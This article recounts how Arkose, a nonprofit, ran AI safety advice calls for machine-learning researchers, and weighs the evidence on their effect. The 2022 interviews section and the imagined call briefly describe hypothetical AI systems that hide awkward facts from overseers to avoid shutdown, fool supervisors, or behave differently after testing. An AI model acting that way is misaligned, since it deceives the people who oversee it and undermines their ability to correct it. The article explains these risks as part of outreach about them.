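# Arkose's one-on-one calls for machine-learning professors, researchers and engineers

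## What Arkose was and where the calls came from

Arkose was a small nonprofit that offered free one-on-one calls to experienced machine-learning professionals who wanted to start working on AI safety or do more of it. AI safety is research and related work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, and Arkose focused on technical research into large-scale risks. Arkose said in its closing statement, *Arkose is Closing*, that its staff spoke with 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025. The organisation was named after a rock and was unrelated to the security company Arkose Labs.

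Arkose offered calls to professors, PhD students, and industry researchers and engineers with experience in machine learning, and turned away people without it. Its *Offering AI safety support calls for ML professionals* (2024) describes a conversation of 30 to 45 minutes, tailored to the person's situation, with pointers to funding, jobs, papers and possible collaborators. Arkose called the people it served "mid-career", though they ranged from doctoral students to full professors. It acknowledged an overlap with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit that also holds one-on-one calls, but saw its specific aim of helping mid-career people into technical work as the difference.

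People in AI safety call this kind of work field-building, which means bringing people, money and connections into a research field rather than doing the research. Arkose's founder, Vael Gates, came to it from academic research, with a PhD from UC Berkeley and a postdoctoral position at Stanford. Gates looked for people to talk to among the authors at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three large annual machine-learning conferences where researchers present much of their best work. Arkose later sent most of its invitations to authors from the same conferences.

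### The 2022 interviews

A forerunner of the calls was a study at Stanford in February and March 2022, in which Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about the future of AI and its risks. According to Arkose's page on the study, *Interviews*, 92 of them were selected at random from NeurIPS or ICML 2021 submissions; the other five were recommended. Most were early in their careers, with 38 PhD students, 8 postdocs and 10 assistant professors. About two thirds of the sample worked only in academia, and the median age was around 30.

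The people Gates emailed were closer to "random" than the people who agreed to talk. Gates's *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022) covers the first 11 conversations to be made public, all with people Gates had emailed cold and paid for their time. The email offered money for an interview on how productive researchers see AI and the future of their field, and did not mention AI safety. Gates later recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors responded, and thought this had skewed the sample towards friendly, sociable people with time to spare.

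In the interview, Gates first asked whether and when AI able to do all current human jobs would arrive, then gave two arguments for concern. The first was the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. Gates's example was an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone, whose designers cannot express that last condition in mathematics. The second argument concerned instrumental incentives. The same system might notice that people could shut it down and leave awkward facts out of its memos to them so that its plans could go ahead. Each argument seemed valid to 55 of the 97 researchers at some point in the conversation. Many were new to the subject, since 76% had heard of AI safety in some form but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

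Gates also asked about working on the problem. Of 55 people with a recorded answer, 13 were potentially interested in alignment research. Almost all of the 13 wanted to learn more first, or needed a more specific research question or some incentive to take it up. Researchers often asked how alignment work might overlap with their own, and looked for concrete technical problems suited to their skills. Gates concluded that outreach had to go beyond a general philosophical case and include projects close enough to researchers' existing work that they could add one without upending their careers.

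The share of 13 in 55, or 24%, probably overstates interest in the whole group. Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments or who thought such AI would never come, to spare them frustration, and asked the question more often in later interviews. If none of the 42 people who weren't asked had been interested, the share of the whole group would have been 13%. The answers were also coded roughly. One person did most of the tagging, without blinding, and Gates corrected some tags but didn't check all of them.

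On 29 July 2022, five to six months after the conversations, Gates emailed two yes-or-no questions to 86 of the 97 interviewees, and 82 replied. Gates's *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2023) reports that 42 of them (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to take a new action in their work. Those are 43% and 12% of everyone interviewed.

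A reply rate of 95% is very high for a follow-up of this kind, so missing replies from unhappy participants cannot explain much of the result. But a "yes" to the first question does not show which way a person's beliefs moved, and a "new action" could be anything from reading a paper to changing a research topic. Participants were also reporting on themselves to the interviewer who had argued the case. Gates did not compare them with similar researchers who had not had the conversation, so nobody can tell how many participants would have changed their views or their work over the same months anyway.

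In the follow-up, none of the 12 people who reported a new action had told Gates during the interview that they would be interested in alignment research, so stated interest was a poor guide to who would act. People who said at the end of the conversation that they had changed their mind about something were more likely to report a lasting effect on their beliefs months later (a rank correlation of 0.49 among 50 people). The researchers' views on the arguments, or on how soon advanced AI would come, did not predict a lasting effect.

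By then Gates believed that established researchers needed individual conversations. Gates wrote in the *Transcripts* post that these researchers have more settled models of the world than students do, and that changing their minds takes a dialogue that connects new ideas to the ones they already hold. Gates also warned young members of effective altruism, the movement from which much AI safety outreach came, against treating researchers as impressionable recruits. Gates thought that friendliness, a grasp of the technical arguments and a Stanford affiliation had all helped in the interviews, so it was unclear whether anyone else could get the same results.

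The study had much in common with Arkose's later calls: a cold email to a conference author, a private conversation of under an hour, reading material to take away, and a question some months later about what had changed. It had a different purpose, though, as its interviewees had agreed to a paid interview about their opinions, whereas Arkose offered advice to people who might want to enter the field. The 51% and 15% therefore come from a forerunner of Arkose's calls and are not results of the calls themselves.

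### The reading survey

Later in 2022, Gates and the researcher Collin Burns tried a method that needed no interviewer, a five-hour survey built around introductory texts and talks on AI safety. They sent it to authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR 2021. The 28 people who completed the pilot rated each of eight items from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

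The results appeared in December 2022 as *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* The researchers preferred technical pieces written for a machine-learning audience, usually by machine-learning researchers, to more philosophical ones. On the three ratings combined, Jacob Steinhardt's "More is Different for AI" came first, followed by a talk by Gates on the interview study and an essay by Sam Bowman addressed to language-processing researchers. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard and Joe Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI came last, although both were popular among effective altruists. In written comments, several participants objected to philosophical approaches and to an emphasis on fear or on existential risk (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe), and asked for empirical evidence.

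With so few readers, the exact ranking means little. One commenter on the post calculated that a gap as large as the one between the top two items' average liking scores, 5.7 and 5.4, would arise by chance about 29% of the time. The gap between the top and bottom of the list is more believable, but its cause is uncertain. Everyone went through the material in the same order and knew who had written it, and Gates both helped organise the survey and wrote one of the items. Another commenter pointed out that the two least popular pieces were perhaps also the most direct about existential risk. If so, the participants may have disliked the message as much as the style, and gentler introductions might draw people towards topics that matter less for the gravest risks.

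The pilot disappointed its organisers as a form of outreach. Eight of the 28 seemed "pretty" or highly interested in alignment afterwards, and two seemed aggravated. Gates wrote in the *Retrospective* that "this ratio is not great" and wanted better numbers before going further. The preference for technical material carried over into Arkose, which kept a public list of AI safety papers that visitors could filter by topic, so researchers could start with work close to their own.

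### From the Field Building Hub to Arkose

Between the interviews and the end of the survey, Gates set up an organisation. In *Announcing the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2022), posted on 28 July, Gates promised projects, mentoring and pay to people who wanted to do field-building. The money came mainly from the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. Gates wanted to reach established researchers because programmes for students already existed, while few people were trying to recruit at PhD level and above. Gates reasoned that people at that level rarely change careers without much support, and that clumsy outreach could do more damage among them than among undergraduates.

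One-on-one outreach to researchers was first on the Hub's list of projects. Gates wanted to test whether other people, with training, could hold conversations like the 97, but called it the "highest-risk" project on the list and thought it might soon prove a bad idea. A few candidates looked promising, but the test was not firmly under way when the money ran out. FTX collapsed in November 2022, Gates stopped hiring within days, and the Hub closed at the start of February 2023. By then it had paid for the analysis of the interviews, the release of most of the transcripts and the reading survey. Gates acknowledged in the *Retrospective* that the Hub had taken on hardly any projects suggested by others and had not mentored newcomers, both of which had been aims.

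The same post contains the first plan for Arkose. Gates intended to drop the Hub's name, leaving it for a more ambitious group, and to work with a smaller team solely on outreach to machine-learning researchers. One-on-one calls were not yet central to the plan. Gates described a "survey + interview(?)" organisation and favoured surveys because they could reach many people, while interviews were tiring for an introvert. Gates also wanted more structured conversations, a scheme to pair AI safety researchers with other AI researchers, and an answer to what someone from a given subfield should read first. Arkose later addressed the last two with introductions to outside experts and a list of papers.

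Later in 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) listed $683,000 in new funding for Arkose's general support. In the fund's process, a panel of recommenders estimates the value of giving more to each applicant, and an algorithm and further discussion turn those estimates into proposed grants. The funders in that round were Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The announcement doesn't confirm that the $683,000 was paid, and the fund warned that some grants on the list might fall through, but Arkose named the fund as its source of money the following year.

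The first calls took place in December 2023. For about two months Arkose found people mostly by email, in what it called a soft launch, and on 15 February 2024 Gates announced the service on the Effective Altruism Forum. The team then consisted of Gates and two operations staff, Zach Thomas and Audra Zook. Soon afterwards Gates advertised for an "AI Safety Call Specialist" to speak with participants, on a nine-month contract at $75,000 to $95,000, with applications due by 30 March. The early calls depended heavily on Gates, the founder. Eight of the ten testimonials on Arkose's home page mention Gates by name, and several praise Gates's knowledge of the field and its people.

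Within months, on 1 August 2024, Arkose introduced Victoria Brook as its incoming executive director in a post titled *Arkose: Organizational Updates & Ways to Get Involved*. Gates stayed on as president in an advisory role and became head of community at FAR AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. Brook had worked for several small AI safety organisations, arranging research events and teaching courses to undergraduates and graduate students. Gates commented under the post that people able to lead this kind of outreach had been hard to find and that Brook had "been doing a great job taking over Arkose so far", which suggests that the handover was already under way.

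Under Brook the team worked from Edinburgh. In a job advertisement from this period, *Operations Lead (Applications Closed)*, Arkose offered a remote post at $70,000 to $90,000 and told applicants that it was still securing funds for 2025 and beyond. It did not find them and closed in 2025.

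## How people were found and who took the calls

Arkose found most of its participants by sending researchers unsolicited emails. It explained why in an application on the crowdfunding website Manifund, sometime between October 2024 and May 2025. Arkose wanted people who could contribute to the AI safety literature quickly, particularly as research leads, who direct projects and supervise others. It also wanted people with little experience of AI safety, because it expected a call to make more difference to them. A researcher who already reads safety papers may well start work in the field without help.

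These two aims are hard to combine, because newcomers have the most to learn before they can lead research and Arkose usually spoke to each person only once. Arkose conceded in the application that this might be "just too hard to do", since changing research direction mid-career is difficult even for people who have become interested.

### The case for approaching people directly

Some evidence suggests that established researchers seldom entered AI safety by the usual routes. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving, a large AI safety funder where its author, Asya, works. Of the 329 respondents, 25% listed a university group among the four biggest influences on their careers, 20% listed 80,000 Hours and 12% listed effective altruism conferences. A professor is unlikely to join a student group. But all the respondents already worked on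 catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and some were early in their careers, so the survey can't show how many senior people would have entered the field without an invitation.

Many academics were also wary of AI safety. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Saphra adds that the subject is now very popular in computer science departments, so some of this wariness has probably gone.

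People in AI safety were already debating direct approaches to such researchers in 2022. That September, in *AI safety field-building projects I'd like to see*, Akash proposed that an organisation read systematically through fields close to alignment, such as mathematics, decision theory and philosophy, and then approach the most promising researchers. Akash reasoned that very talented people have already shown their ability in published work, so a recruiter can identify them before they apply for anything. Akash urged anyone considering this to consult experienced community-builders and safety researchers first, and noted that people disagreed about how to weigh the possible benefits against the risks. Gates replied that most people would be a poor fit for the job, because experienced researchers have more complicated status hierarchies than an outsider can see at first. Gates also cautioned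 against trying it alone.

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made a similar case after Arkose had closed. It says the main way into AI safety is a fellowship designed for people at the start of their careers. To join one, an established professional would have to leave a job and take a large pay cut for about three months, with no guarantee of work afterwards. The post recommends choosing people by their track record and inviting them directly. Its model is Praxis, an event whose organisers used competition results to find the best debaters of the past decade, then invited them to two days of talks about AI safety.

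The proposal is mostly about filling jobs in communications, operations and management. Its author thinks a week of reading and a weekend workshop might be enough preparation for them. One commenter was "pretty skeptical" of that, and thought some of the obstacles might be useful in selecting committed people. The doubt about preparation applies more strongly to Arkose, because leading research takes much deeper knowledge of the field. But a paper at a major machine-learning conference is better evidence of research ability than a debating trophy is of management skill.

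### Was the field short of researchers?

Arkose's case depended on AI safety needing more researchers, and it listed the possibility that the field didn't need them as one of three main ways the project could fail. Many of the jobs and grants it most wanted people to apply for were already very competitive. Arkose argued that experienced machine-learning researchers could learn the subject and compete for these openings better than junior applicants. It also thought the real shortage might be of highly talented researchers, in which case approaching senior people still made sense. If there were too few openings even for them, Arkose would consider focusing on academics, who can work on safety in their existing posts, though it admitted that this was a lot to ask without dedicated funding.

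Later evidence mostly supports the preference for experience. MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with AI safety mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They said the field had many talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them, so organisations hired only those who could work with little guidance. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of about three years of writing on the subject, reaches much the same conclusion, though it draws on the MATS interviews and so is not independent evidence. It estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, and identifies research managers as especially hard to find.

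Kairos and Constellation's *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, from April 2026, names competent generalists, such as programme managers and founders, as one of the largest shortages. The two organisations were launching a residency for generalists at the time, so they had an interest in training them, just as MATS has an interest in training researchers.

According to the MATS interviews, employers most trusted candidates they had worked with or who came strongly recommended by a colleague they knew. This suggests a difficulty for Arkose's approach, because a professor who first hears about AI safety on a call has neither advantage. The field lacked senior people who also knew AI safety, and Arkose could supply them only if participants did a lot of work after the call.

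### The risk of putting people off

Gates had warned in 2022 that clumsy outreach could do harm, and Arkose responded by growing slowly. In its Manifund application, it said it wanted "to avoid portraying AI safety as junior or inexpert to experienced professionals", and that each caller needed to understand the technical literature. It considered hiring a specialist to hold more calls, but would do so only if it found someone exceptional.

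Arkose acknowledged that some people had found its calls actively unhelpful. It thought such cases were rare and offered examples on request. Its feedback forms could not show how rare they were, because only about half of participants filled them in and people who ignored the invitation never saw one. A researcher irritated by an unsolicited email would most likely not have replied. The harm from one ignored email is probably small, but Arkose sent thousands, and it later guessed that worries about this risk might have deterred funders.

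### From database to booking

Arkose kept a database of machine-learning professionals and looked in particular for authors whose work NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR had accepted. In late 2023 it ranked its leads and started with the people it thought most likely to be interested in AI safety. Its closing statement describes the selection a little differently, as a filter for those "most likely to benefit from a call". Someone already interested is more likely to reply but may gain less from the conversation. Arkose's public accounts do not give its criteria for judging interest or benefit.

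Every week Arkose invited 200 to 500 people from the database to book a call. In a reply on Manifund, it called the emails "only very coarsely personalised", with one version for academics and another for people in industry, for example. Arkose left detailed matching to a person's research for the call itself. The emails took much less work than the close reading of individual researchers that Akash had imagined, so a team of two or three could contact a large part of a small population. Keeping up the supply of names also took work, and the operations lead job that Arkose advertised in October 2024 included overseeing contractors for data collection and developing the outreach emails.

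### Response rates

Overall, 2.3% of the people Arkose emailed responded. Arkose did not say whether a response meant a booking or any reply at all. For comparison, Gates recalled a rate below 5% for the paid interviews of 2022.

Emails to conference authors led to fewer calls than the stated email volume and response rate would suggest. At a 2.3% response rate, 200 to 500 emails a week would bring in about 5 to 12 responses, but the emails led to 179 calls over some 78 weeks, or about 2.3 a week. Either at least half of the responses led to no call, or Arkose did not consistently send that many emails. If every response had led to a call, 179 calls would have required only about 7,800 emails, or 100 a week.

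Both explanations are plausible. A polite refusal may have counted as a response, and some people who book a call never turn up. The team was also very small and changed its director halfway through, which could easily have interrupted the emails. If the team did keep sending emails at that rate, it took between 90 and 220 of them to produce one call.

The rate fell from 2.9% to 1.7% after Brook took over from Gates. Arkose did not publish how many emails either figure is based on. If each were based on 4,000 emails, or 20 weeks at the lowest stated volume, a gap that large would hardly ever arise by chance.

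Arkose gave two causes in its Manifund application. First, it had worked through its best leads and was now writing to people it was less sure about. Second, Gates had been on Pacific time but Brook was in Britain, so the many researchers in the United States had to book in the morning. Nine in the morning in California is five in the afternoon in Edinburgh. When it advertised for a call specialist in early 2024, Arkose had stated a strong preference for someone on roughly US hours.

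The first cause would have produced a gradual decline that began while Gates was still in charge, and week-by-week figures could have shown whether this happened. The second depends on what counted as a response, since awkward hours would reduce bookings but should have little effect on whether people replied to the email. A third possibility, which Arkose did not list, is that Gates's Stanford connection may have made the early invitations more persuasive. Brook's earlier background was in medicine and neuroscience. Because the leads, the hours and the director all changed within the same period, their effects cannot be separated using the two rates alone.

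Arkose was looking for new leads, which it expected to improve the rate. It also worked on the wording of its emails, its public image and Brook's hours. It named the small number of suitable people as another main reason the project could fail, though it noted that more researchers join the population every year.

### Referrals, requests and other groups

The remaining participants came through referrals or asked for a call on Arkose's website, which had one form for applicants and another for people recommending someone. Arkose named MATS and 80,000 Hours as sources. Most of these people selected themselves, and they were generally more familiar with AI safety than those recruited by email. Arkose tried to increase referrals but concluded that much of the difference it made, compared with what would have happened anyway, came from direct outreach. It considered running a stall or event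 at machine-learning conferences, rewarding people for referrals, and advertising through the computer science departments of leading universities.

Arkose also tried contacting cybersecurity professionals and wanted to do more of it, but did not publish the results. The choice looks sensible in hindsight. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI companies' vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board required information-security skills, and says that very few programmes train people for this work. Astrophysicists were another possibility, because they are used to machine learning and very large datasets. Arkose ruled out recruiting for governance because it thought other organisations were better placed to do it.

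### Who took the calls

Email outreach supplied 66% of Arkose's first 223 calls and 62% of the nearly 300 it had held by the spring of 2025. The final count was 179 of 311, or 58%. By these counts, only about 32 of the last 88 calls came from outreach, a little over a third. That fits with the lower response rate, although the final count covers only emails to conference authors and the count at 223 calls may have included other emails.

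After each outreach call, Arkose assessed how much the person had known about AI safety beforehand. By the spring of 2025, it judged that 46% had no prior knowledge and another 25% were "sympathetic", meaning they had heard vague arguments but were largely unfamiliar with the field. Arkose therefore reached newcomers by email, as it had intended. But these two groups made up about 44% of all calls, and the people who came by other routes mostly knew more. Arkose told donors that it focused on people new to AI safety, but perhaps half of its calls were with people who already knew something about it.

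Arkose did not track location closely. It had data for 56% of calls, mostly those from direct outreach, and 90% of these were with people in the United States, Britain or the rest of Europe. The other 17 included calls with people in China, Korea and Singapore. Arkose said the figures might contain errors but expected them to be broadly right.

Arkose's website listed Google, IBM, the self-driving car company Cruise, Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Oxford and the University of Hong Kong among participants' employers. The people who gave testimonials there included professors, postdocs, PhD students and engineers. At least four of the eight who gave their names were already doing safety research or had decided to move into it, so they are a poor guide to the newcomers Arkose reached by email.

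In August 2024 Arkose published a chart of the main groups it supported and what it hoped each would do next. Its written accounts do not give separate counts of the professors, students and engineers who took part. Without those counts, it is hard to judge how well Arkose reached potential research leads, since a professor with a laboratory can direct a new project much sooner than a PhD student can.

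## What happened on a call and afterwards

Arkose's calls lasted 37 minutes on average and ranged from 10 to 79 minutes. Of the 311 people Arkose spoke to, 96% had a single call and about a dozen had a second or third. Those who had one call got any further help by email, from the website or from an outside expert.

In its closing statement, Arkose listed five things it focused on during a call. The caller introduced catastrophic and existential risks from AI, discussed research directions related to the participant's expertise, and described specific opportunities, such as jobs and grants. The caller also gave feedback on any plans the participant already had for getting involved and, where it seemed appropriate, offered an introduction to an expert. Equal time for all five would have left about seven minutes each, so the caller had to choose which to prioritize.

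The attempt to link research directions to a person's expertise followed from the 2022 interviews. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates suspected that researchers who were asked whether they would work on alignment had "maybe heard" a narrower question, which was whether they had enough freedom to add a project related to their current research. Some also took alignment to mean ethics. A caller therefore had to explain what the work involved before participants could sensibly say whether it interested them.

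### Different calls for different people

With people new to AI safety, Arkose began with the reasons for concern about large-scale risks, then moved to technical work relevant to their background and ways to get involved. Gates had found in the interviews that people generally had to believe very capable AI would someday arrive before they would worry about it, so a sceptical newcomer might spend much of the half hour on that point.

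People who already knew the field needed this introduction less. Arkose thought it could help them most by knowing what AI safety organisations needed and recommending specific next steps.

In the spring of 2025 Carmen Csilla Medina, a commenter on Manifund, asked Arkose how it pitched the subject to people who had not sought it out. Medina guessed that people with stable jobs would not want "career coaching". Arkose agreed that this framing was often wrong, especially for academics. It preferred to stress the possible positive impact and "the simple legitimacy of the work", telling researchers that they could publish it at top conferences and get funding for it. The call often then moved to a more technical discussion of how the work overlapped with their own research. With professors in particular, the caller often mentioned funds that were open at the time.

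This pitch was well suited to academics who thought of AI safety as a fringe concern or something like a religion. It also required less of them than a career change would. Arkose said that AI safety had become broad enough that it often overlapped somewhat with a person's research. But the topic closest to someone's existing work may not be the one that matters most for large-scale risks, and a researcher could leave the call with a publishable project and little interest in the reasons Arkose cared about it. Starting with the risks, as Arkose did with newcomers, made this less likely.

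### The caller's job

Arkose's job advertisement from early 2024, *AI Safety Call Specialist (9-month fixed term)*, gives the fullest description of the caller's work. The specialist would hold several 30-minute calls a day and follow up on each one by sending messages, introducing participants to experts and possible collaborators, and finding out whether Arkose could help with unusual requests. The specialist would also keep up with new research and job openings, and maintain Arkose's network of experts.

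Arkose wanted someone who enjoyed talking to mid-career professionals and could explore other points of view while still arguing for their own. Applicants did not have to be experts in AI safety. Ideally they could skim a paper's abstract and explain its main idea to a technical person, or describe in one sentence what scalable oversight is and why it matters. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. In a hiring process that resembled the job, candidates drafted what they might say to an example professional and held a practice call with Gates, who played an AI researcher. The final stage was a two-day paid trial.

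Someone who met this standard could tell a professor which parts of the field were relevant, but would probably struggle to judge whether the professor's idea for an experiment was any good. Arkose left that kind of conversation to its outside advisors.

### The papers, the database and the opportunities page

The website gave participants something to use after the call. Arkose's *AI Safety Papers*, which it put together with input from experts, began with four overviews of the risks and of the research meant to reduce them. It then covered five areas of technical work:

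- testing models for dangerous capabilities
- interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs
- robustness to attacks and unfamiliar situations
- scalable oversight
- deception by AI systems, and ways to detect or control it

Each area had three or four main readings and a short explanation of why the problem mattered, so a researcher could get through the part closest to their own work in an afternoon or two. The further reading included the essays by Jacob Steinhardt and Sam Bowman that had done well in the 2022 reading survey, but left out the two least popular items, by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* was one of the four opening papers, so Arkose still presented the gravest risks to its technical audience.

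Arkose also ran a newsletter of opportunities and a public database of researchers interested in AI safety, many of them professors. It adapted the database from an older one by the researcher Sören Mindermann. Visitors could filter the entries by institution and role, or look for people hiring for academic posts. A PhD student could use it to find a postdoctoral position, and a professor to find collaborators.

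Callers relied on a public list for jobs, funding and computing power. The archived version, Arkose's *Opportunities* (2025), dates from 27 May 2025, shortly before the organisation closed. The jobs included research posts at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The funding sources included the Challenge Fund of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Researchers who needed computing power could request early access to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project for studying the inner workings of large models. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, offered experienced people year-long residencies paying $100,000 to $300,000 and unpaid visits of three to six months.

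The residencies would have suited an engineer ready to leave a job, while the grants would have been more useful to a professor with a laboratory. Five of the six funding entries with a stated deadline had already passed it by the last update. Arkose may have kept some of them to show what funders had recently been willing to support. The caller's knowledge of which funding was still open must have been very useful to anyone faced with such a long list.

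Arkose encouraged professors to return to the page whenever they were looking for funding. This was sensible because it expected to speak to them only once, and academics need new grants every few years.

### An illustration

The following call is imagined, but it uses the topics and resources that Arkose described. Suppose that in late May 2025 a professor who has never read an AI safety paper accepts an emailed invitation. The professor works on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. (Gates had hoped to reach more people in this subfield after the 2022 interviews, because they seemed more sympathetic to the arguments, but warned that the data on subfields were too messy to trust.)

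The caller starts by asking what the professor works on. Gates had opened the same way in *Interview with cvgig* (2022), one of the earlier research interviews, and then asked what the researcher was most excited and most worried about in AI. The professor's group trains robots by rewarding behaviour that a human supervisor approves of. The caller asks what happens when the supervisor is fooled, for example by a robot hand that only appears to hold an object. The professor knows this problem well, and the caller then explains that it could become dangerous with a much more capable system, whose plans or code no supervisor could fully check.

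The professor replies that companies will test such systems before releasing them, an objection Gates had often heard in 2022. The caller answers that a system might behave well during testing and differently afterwards, and that researchers are still working out how to detect this. The professor is interested but asks whether a PhD student could build a career on the topic. The caller mentions recent papers on scalable oversight and a fund accepting applications. Before the call ends, the professor sets a goal of reading two papers and sketching a possible project within a month.

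That afternoon the caller emails the professor the two papers and links to the fund and the database. In the same email, the caller introduces the professor to an advisor who works on scalable oversight. A month later, Arkose writes to ask how the reading went.

### Goals and email support

When Arkose announced the service in February 2024, it offered to support people as needed for six months after a call by helping them think through new options, following up on their plans and telling them about new resources. It later added a more structured scheme, in which participants set goals for their next steps and Arkose checked in with them. By the time Arkose closed, 114 people had set goals, or 37% of everyone it had spoken to.

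Setting a goal takes more commitment than saying that a call was helpful, so 114 is encouraging. It is much weaker evidence about what people did next, because the closing statement doesn't include how many people reached their goals, and a goal could be as small as reading a paper. Arkose also did not say when the scheme began. If the earliest participants never had the option, more than 37% of those who were offered it accepted.

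### Introductions to advisors

Arkose kept a list of AI safety experts willing to talk to participants. The list had 38 experts when Arkose applied for funding on Manifund and 41 when Arkose closed. Arkose matched participants with experts by research interests and career stage, and introduced them only when the fit was good. The expert could then give a more technical overview of the literature or discuss a particular project in depth.

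Six weeks after introducing a participant to an expert, Arkose asked the participant how it had gone. By the time of the Manifund application, 14 people had answered, and nine of them had spoken to the expert. Six of the nine rated the connection "valuable" and the other three "extremely valuable". Arkose also had feedback from nine experts who had spoken to a participant, and seven were positive.

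The ratings suggest that the matching worked well when a conversation took place. But five of the 14 respondents had not spoken to the expert after six weeks, even though both sides had been offered a suitable match. With so few answers, the true share of introductions that led to a conversation could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. The share may have been lower among people who did not answer, since someone who never wrote to the expert has little reason to fill in a form about it.

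Advisors' time does not seem to have been scarce. Even if Arkose had introduced all 311 participants to an advisor, the 41 advisors would have averaged about eight introductions each over a year and a half. The load would have been uneven, because some research topics are much more popular than others, but Arkose probably could have made more introductions or reminded people about the ones they had not followed up on.

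### One call each

Arkose defended the single call as a compromise. It thought one good conversation with somebody who knew both the research and the openings could give a professional a fairly thorough introduction and still leave time to reach many others. It planned at least 300 calls over the following year, and thought it could hold around 450 if it freed more of Brook's time, or up to 800 with a dedicated specialist.

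The format also suited the people Arkose wanted to reach. A professor who would never join a three-month fellowship may well spare half an hour, which is long enough for the caller to see whether they are interested. One call may have been enough for people who already had a plan, because it takes only a few minutes to give someone a contact or tell them about a grant.

Newcomers needed more help, and Arkose acknowledged that it was trying to bring them into the field "with minimal support". Participants in the 2022 interviews, which were also single conversations, had reported effects on their beliefs far more often than new actions. Brad Knox, a computer science professor who praised Arkose's help on its website, had "a few calls and emails" with Gates, more contact than almost anyone else had.

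Arkose also probably didn't have to limit people to one call to reach so many. It spoke to about four new people a week on average, for a total of about two and a half hours. A second call of the same length with each of the 114 people who set goals would have added less than an hour a week. Preparation and follow-up would have taken longer than the calls, and Brook was also running the organisation, but the extra work looks manageable. These participants had already chosen a next step, so a second call could have dealt with whatever was stopping them from taking it.

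Some participants would have declined a second call, and Arkose occasionally held second calls when it thought they were appropriate. By the spring of 2025 it wanted to provide more support after calls, but it needed new funding to do so.

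## Reported results, cost and the closure

The main evidence that Arkose's calls worked came from a feedback form it sent participants straight after their first call. The form asked how much they thought the call would change their involvement in AI safety. About half filled it in, and nearly four in five of those reported that the call had accelerated their involvement. Arkose published this result five times as the number of calls grew.

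| Date | Calls held | Answers | Reported acceleration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | 161 | 86 | 79% | Arkose, announcement of new director |
| October 2024 | 188 | 99 | 79% | Arkose, job advertisement |
| Between October 2024 and May 2025 | 223 | 115 | 77% | Arkose, Manifund application |
| May 2025 | nearly 300 | about half | 79% | Arkose, funding appeal |
| At closure in 2025 | 311 | 52%, or about 162 | 78% | Arkose, closing statement |

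Each row includes the people in the rows above it. Subtracting the first row from the last leaves about 76 later respondents, of whom about 58, or 76%, reported acceleration. The result therefore held among later participants, even though fewer of them came through email outreach.

### The size of the reported acceleration

Most of the reported accelerations were short. Of the 86 people in Arkose's first count, 53 (61.6%) expected to become involved up to three months sooner and 12 (13.9%) between three and twelve months sooner. Another three (3.5%) reported a "significant trajectory change". Arkose later explained that people in this category could not put a number on the effect. The other 18 reported no acceleration.

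The most common answer in the count of 115 was one to three months, which 42 people gave. By then, at least 61 people had reported an acceleration of three months or less, so about 20 of them must have expected to start less than a month sooner. The number of trajectory changes was still three. At the earlier rate, about one of the 29 new answers would have been a trajectory change, so finding none is only weak evidence that the rate fell.

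The average acceleration in the first count was roughly two months. This assumes 1.5 months for each of the 53 people and 7.5 months for each of the 12, which makes about 170 months, divided by all 86 respondents. The 12 people account for more than half of the total. The total excludes the three trajectory changes, though they could matter more than everything it includes.

In its 2025 appeal, Arkose called an acceleration of one to three months "a great outcome" for a senior professional such as a professor. That is plausible if the professor brings a laboratory into the field, but much less plausible for a PhD student who reads a few papers sooner. Arkose did not break down the answers by career stage.

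It did compare its two callers. Of those who gave feedback, 79% reported acceleration after a call with Gates and 76% after a call with Brook. Gates also reviewed a number of Brook's calls and was enthusiastic about them. This is encouraging, because after the 2022 interviews it was unclear whether anyone else could get Gates's results. But only 38 people had given feedback on Brook's calls, so Brook's true rate could plausibly have been almost 20 points lower than Gates's, or more than 10 points higher. (Arkose credited Gates with 153 calls and Brook with 81, which makes 234 rather than 223. It may have taken the figures on different dates or counted repeat calls differently.)

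### How far to trust the 78%

In the summary of its closing statement, Arkose wrote that 78% of the 311 professionals had reported acceleration, and explained in a footnote that only 52% had given feedback. This means that about 126 people reported acceleration, or 41% of everyone Arkose spoke to. A reader who missed the footnote would think the number was about 243.

The other 149 people did not answer. The true share is between 41%, if the call accelerated none of them, and 88%, if it accelerated all of them. Neither extreme is likely. People who got nothing from a call have less reason to fill in a form about it, but busy professors also ignore forms after useful calls. If the call accelerated nonrespondents half as often as respondents, the overall share would be about 59%.

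These bounds take every answer at face value, but the answers may be unreliable. People answered straight after the call, so they were predicting their own behaviour, and stated interest had been a poor guide to later action in the 2022 interviews. Participants had also just received free help from a friendly person who plainly hoped they would get involved, so some may have answered generously out of courtesy. Courtesy can't explain everything, though, since more than a fifth of respondents did not report any acceleration.

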